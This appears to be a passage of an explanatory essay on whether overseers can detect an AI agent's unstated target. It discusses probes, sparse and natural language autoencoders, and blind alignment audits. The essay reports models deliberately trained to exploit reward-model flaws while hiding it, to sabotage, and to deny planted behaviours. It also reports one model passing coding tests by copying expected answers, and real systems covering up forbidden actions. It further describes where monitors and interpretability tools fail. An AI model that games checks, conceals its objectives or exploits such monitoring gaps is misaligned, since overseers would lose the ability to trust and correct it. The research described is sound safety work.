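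A tester who followed Marken's steps one switch at a time could still miss the machine's target. When the tester flips a switch, the machine flips that same switch back only one time in eight, so each visible switch would fail the test for the controlled variable. But the machine still responds to a disturbance that should have made no difference to it, and that response is a useful clue. An overseer with no candidate target can therefore start by disturbing many things and recording which disturbances get a response.

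This works because the visible switches feed into the same count as the hidden one. If the tester could not reach any of the switches in the machine's group, no disturbance would produce a response. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) argues more generally that what psychology experiments can reveal about the process behind a person's behaviour depends critically on how rich and controllable the disturbances are. It recommends virtual environments, in which experimenters can change many conditions in real time and repeat the changes exactly. Software agents could suit this method better than people, because a tester can often reset an agent and rerun the same episode with one thing changed.

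### Programs that propose variables

Researchers have also built programs that look for variables without a person suggesting them. Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict the next frames of a video after compressing the current ones into a short list of numbers. They then estimated how short the list could be. For a double pendulum, the estimate was 4.7, close to the four variables that physicists use (two angles and two speeds). They could roughly match some of the network's variables to the angles, but others had no obvious meaning.

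This method assumes that the video shows everything relevant. It also looks for quantities that help predict change, so it can miss a perfectly steered variable, which does not change. For example, a program that compressed snapshots of all eight switches could use seven bits and discard the parity, because the parity was always the same. Needing only seven bits instead of eight would still be a clue that something was being held constant.

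AI Poincaré, a program that Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark introduced in 2021, searches for conserved quantities by comparing the number of variables that describe a system with the number of dimensions its path explores. Each missing dimension indicates a quantity that stays constant, such as energy. A steered variable would leave a similar gap, so the program could not distinguish it from a conserved quantity by observing undisturbed motion alone. Disturbing the system would distinguish them, because a frictionless pendulum keeps its new energy after a push, while a thermostat returns a chilled room to its old temperature.

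AI Poincaré needs a record of the system's full state, and it works on quantities that vary smoothly. Parity does not vary smoothly, because flipping any switch reverses it. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a theorem that any method that learns parities only from averages over the data needs either exponentially many averages or exponentially precise ones. Neural networks usually learn by averaging over batches of examples, so they are likely to struggle with a parity of many variables, even without noise.

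A third method, *dynamic Markov blanket detection*, looks for objects and their boundaries. Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead (2025) wrote a program that labels each small element of a system as part of an object's interior, its boundary or its surroundings, and updates the labels as the object moves. All influence between the interior and the surroundings passes through the boundary, so the program might help find the bottlenecks that MacDermott and colleagues' theorem requires. It assumes that someone has recorded the elements that make up the boundary. It also identifies only where an object ends, not what the object is steering.

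The developers of these three programs demonstrated them on physical systems or simulations, none of which involved an AI agent. Beck and Ramstead's examples were a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, a simulated cell and a mathematical model of chaotic motion. A trial with an agent could combine the programs with the test for the controlled variable. For example, while the agent worked in a simulated office, a program could list quantities that stayed constant from one episode to the next, and the tester could disturb each one to see whether the agent restored it. The program could list only quantities computed from what the simulator recorded. If the agent's target depended on anything else, the tester might see the agent respond to a disturbance but could not tell what the response was for.

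## Can inspection of a model's internals find it?

The information a neural network needs to restore a variable should exist somewhere inside it as numbers. As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers produces *activations*, long lists of numbers that later layers use. Anyone who has the model's files can record all of them. An overseer with this access has the complete record, unlike the observer whose camera misses a switch, but still has to work out what the numbers represent.

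Inspection is easier when the overseer already suspects a particular target, because confirming the suspicion takes labelled examples and a small classifier. Without a suspicion, the overseer has to break the model's activations into components, or have another model describe them, and then recognise a target among the results.

### Probes for a named variable

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a chosen variable from a network's activations. To test whether a chess program's activations contain the information that its king is in check, you record them in thousands of positions, label each position "check" or "no check", train the probe on most of the positions and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts the labels accurately on the test positions, the activations contain the information. Because the probe needs labels, people can only use it to look for a variable that someone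 has already named.

The result also depends on how powerful the probe is. A *linear* probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Suppose a network's activations list the positions of eight switches. A linear probe can correctly classify the number of "on" switches as even or odd in at most 64% of the 256 settings, even though the list determines the answer. A probe with an extra layer can classify every setting correctly, but it would be doing the counting itself, so its success would not show that the network counts. If the network acts on whether the number is even, it must compute this at a later stage, where a linear probe may be able to read it.

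### A language model finding its way across a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind for a goal-seeking language model. It tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on moving across a grid to a goal square one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from empty to full mazes, and the model could see the whole grid as text. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest.

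The researchers then trained probes to predict what was in each square (the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside the grid) from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. On 11-by-11 grids, a probe with an extra layer classified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurry. They usually marked the true goal square as a goal, but also several of its neighbours. Even on the largest grids, the probe's top prediction for the position of the agent or the goal was off by less than two squares on average.

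On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from the model's inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the moves as a whole fit the real grid better than the decoded map (87% against 83%, averaged over grid sizes). The fit to the decoded map improved when they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but having more candidates also makes it easier for a move to fit one of them.

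Another decoder, used to read the model's plans, correctly predicted its next move 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% for guessing. Using activations from before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Accuracy at decoding the map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after. An overseer who probed only at the end would have predicted the next move more accurately but lost much of the information about where the model was going.

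To check whether the model used the information the probes had read, the researchers replaced some of its activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the positions the probes had read had no effect, and the model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. They call these experiments preliminary. For now, the probes show that the model contains a rough map, but not that it uses the copy they found to make its choices.

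Everyone in this study knew the target because the researchers had put it in the prompt. The closest thing to an unintended target appeared in the model's behaviour. When the researchers placed a useless key in a grid with no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A probe with the five labels above could not have identified keys as a target.

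### Can a probe detect goals in general?

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to detect goal-directedness without naming a goal. They call a policy goal-directed if it is close to optimal for a *sparse* reward, one given in only a few situations, because earning such a reward should require looking several steps ahead. In simulated worlds with ten states, a classifier could partly distinguish policies that were optimal for some reward from random ones. The most useful sign was that random policies chose to stay where they were more often.

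As an analogy for language models, they trained copies of Llama 2 7B on maths problems, scoring some copies on every *token* (a word or piece of a word) and others on one random token per text. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their activations. When they applied it to copies trained on a different set of maths problems, it rated those scored on one token per text as the most sparsely trained, followed by those scored on ten and then those scored on every token.

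A test like this would be very useful to an overseer, since it might reveal that a system was steering something before anyone had guessed what. But the classifier detects how the developers scored the model. All the copies had the same task, predicting text, and the experiment gives no independent evidence that the sparsely scored copies looked further ahead or had more of a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any probe of this kind could work. Two systems, or two parts of one system, can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks do not encode goals directly.

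The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that it is hard to reuse a probe on a separately trained network. Shuffling the units in a network's hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so networks with identical behaviour can have very different lists of weights. But an overseer normally has one model to inspect and can train a probe on that model's activations. Xu and Rivera's classifier did work across models, but these were all copies of one original.

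Their other objection, that a goal may lie partly outside the system that has it, is harder to answer. A mouse might learn to find cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. Someone who could read its brain perfectly would find "yellow", and would have to look at the maze to learn that the yellow things are cheese. They also cite research in which mice's brain cells tracked progress through a task without representing a particular goal. In both cases, an overseer inspecting the internals would find something real but could easily fail to recognise it as part of a target.

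### Dividing activations into features

The most common way to search without a named variable is to use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns a very large dictionary by reconstructing activations, each from only a few dictionary entries. Researchers call these entries *features*. People don't choose them, so in principle one could represent a variable nobody has thought of.

The features come without names, and there can be millions of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes the usual solution, which is to have another language model explain each feature in ordinary language. This works well for a feature that responds to texts about regulation, but the explanation is likely to be vague or wrong if the texts share nothing a reader would notice.

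Researchers may throw such features away. For *AuditBench*, a benchmark of auditing tools, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) kept only the points in a text where the active features seemed to share a theme, because the others "likely reflect noise". This filter is a sensible way to get readable results, and most of what it removes is probably noise, but it would not distinguish noise from a feature for an alien variable. A related method reads the concepts in a model's middle layers as tokens from its vocabulary. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that also removes tokens that seem spurious.

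### Comparing a model before and after training

If a model acquired its target recently, an overseer can compare it with an earlier version by running the same texts through both and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Most of what the two versions share cancels out, which leaves much less to interpret. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Minder and others showed in 2025 that an automated investigator using such differences could infer the subject of a model's extra training much more accurately than one that could only prompt the model.

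This requires an earlier version of the model that lacks the target. If a habit formed gradually during the main training, there would be no clean earlier version to use. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, so models altered this way may be easier to audit than models whose problems emerge more diffusely.

### Having a model describe activations in words

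A probe normally returns a number or a single word. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, such as what that model is assuming about its user. An overseer still has to think of the question, and researchers must already know the answers to the training questions.

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation without needing a question about it. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can check such a description directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. The developers therefore train two copies of the model together. One writes a description of the activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The description scores higher the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

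In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the finished descriptions let the second copy account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. They also led to at least one discovery that nobody had asked for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. The researchers suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

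The descriptions also often mention books or quote sentences that do not appear in the text the model was reading, although the general theme is usually right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust claims more when they recur over several neighbouring tokens.

A description can also leave things out, and the training does little to discourage this. If a variable accounts for 0.1% of the variation in the activations, omitting it lowers the score by only 0.1% of the maximum, while even good descriptions fall 20% to 40% short of that maximum. The variable could still determine what the model does. Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, because they also learn by reconstructing activations, and the size of a signal is a poor guide to its influence on behaviour.

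The descriptions can also report a variable only as far as ordinary language can express it. To keep them readable, the developers first trained the describing copy on ordinary summaries and then penalised it for straying too far from normal text. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions turned into gibberish while the rebuilt activations kept improving. The gibberish may have been only a more compact code for things English can express, but it may also have carried information for which English has no convenient words. The finished descriptions work through their ordinary meaning, since the second copy did almost as well when the researchers paraphrased them or translated them into French.

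### Blind audits

The best test of these methods is to plant an objective in a model and see whether people who don't know it can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025. They first trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 flaws supposedly shared by all *reward models* (the systems that score a model's answers during training), such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

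Of the four teams that investigated, three had the model's weights and training data. All three found the objective, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary conversation with the model. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. The result shows how much access matters, but it is weaker evidence about the value of inspecting internals, because the successful teams could also search documents that explicitly described the objective.

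Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later separated the two kinds of access by giving automated auditors a model trained in the same way but withholding the training data. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder could still find the objective, and the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes mentioned the fictitious study by name. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text did not help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for flaws in reward models. The choice of layer also mattered. When the researchers trained the natural language autoencoder on a layer two thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions mentioned individual flaws but not the idea that connected them.

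AuditBench is a broader test, with 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to some country, and was also trained not to admit to it. An automated auditor, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates each model and makes ten guesses about its planted behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
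|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's replies, with help from a second model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with the same help | 58.0% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not look inside the model. Tools that do, including sparse autoencoders and models that answer questions about activations, raised the auditor's success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models and made almost no difference on the next group. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. Pushing models towards honesty made many of them confess to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

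Some tools found the right evidence, but the auditor did not use it. One model had learned to pass coding tests by copying the expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor, Haiku 4.5, kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger auditor might have made the connection. Still, as in the rubber band experiments, recognising a correct hypothesis was easier than coming up with it.

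Other automated audits have had more success with problems that were easier to find. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

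Ordinary English can express all of these objectives, because the developers had to write documents, instructions or examples to plant them, and an answer for the grader to check guesses against. Like the earlier experiments on secret knowledge, these audits therefore provide little evidence about whether inspection can find targets that humans have no words for.

AuditBench gives a hint of how much written descriptions in a model's training help an auditor. Half its models learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and the other half from conversations demonstrating it. With the milder training against confession, an auditor limited to conversation found 40% of the described behaviours and about 34% of the demonstrated ones. With the best tool, which has the model continue plain text, the auditor found 87% of the described behaviours. The gains were much smaller for the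 demonstrated ones, where the model had no written description to recite.

### New words for machine concepts

In their 2025 position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people should coin new words for machines' concepts, as they do for new concepts of their own. They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, so existing words will often describe a machine's concepts badly. A good new word would be general enough to use in many contexts and precise enough to be informative.

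The technique is to add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it, using examples that show the concept. You can then use the word in a prompt. In the first demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of a model's answers and another made the answers more varied.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt and colleagues taught models new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the models to explain the words in English. To check an explanation, they put it in a prompt in place of the new word and saw whether it had the same effect. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that seem unrelated to the concept to people but change the model's behaviour in much the same way as the new word.

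Those synonyms are modest evidence that a model's concepts can differ from the human ones they resemble. However, the experiments did not test unnamed concepts, because the researchers had a name for each concept and chose the examples to fit it. A natural next step would be to train a new word on the texts that most strongly activate an unlabelled feature. Overseers could then ask the model whether a plan depends on what the word refers to. They could do this without fully understanding the word, much as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves learned to use ideas that nobody had named for them. The overseers would, however, be relying on the model to answer honestly.

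### From a feature to a target

Finding a feature that represents a variable does not show that the model steers that variable. A thermometer and a thermostat both represent a room's temperature, but only the thermostat controls it. You can tell them apart by warming the sensor with your hand. A thermostat will turn the heating off and the room will get colder, while a thermometer will have no effect on the room. Similarly, an overseer could raise a model's internal estimate of a variable and see whether the model acts to bring the real variable down.

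Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 that it would be rewarded for even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of one of its activations and changed "reward" to "penalty". They used a second copy of the model to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the information about reward was guiding its choice, although the researchers had to understand the description to edit it.

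Unlabelled features are harder to test, but an overseer could strengthen or weaken each one in turn while an agent works and note which changes affect the agent's behaviour. Doing this for millions of features would take a large but feasible amount of computing. As with disturbances from outside, though, the overseer may see the agent act without learning what the action is for.

A target may also have no feature of its own. A network that keeps an even number of switches on might have a clear feature for each of eight switches and combine them over many small steps in later layers. The recent neuron findings suggest that an overseer can often label such features correctly, but an overseer who labeled all eight could still miss that the network keeps the number even. An agent can also keep part of its target outside the network. If a file lists the values to maintain and the agent rereads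 it before each task, the network needs only a general habit of following the file. The network's activations will contain the target while the agent is reading, but an overseer who examines them at other times may not find it.

To catch a target spread over many features, researchers would need to explain how the features combine to produce behaviour. Finding such explanations was long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers need to monitor their activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic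 Vision for Interpretability*.

Lindsey says Claude and other systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team now concentrates on monitoring for misbehaviour that models do not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. This is a reasonable response, but monitoring requires some idea of what misbehaviour looks like, and an investigation begins only after somebody has noticed a problem.
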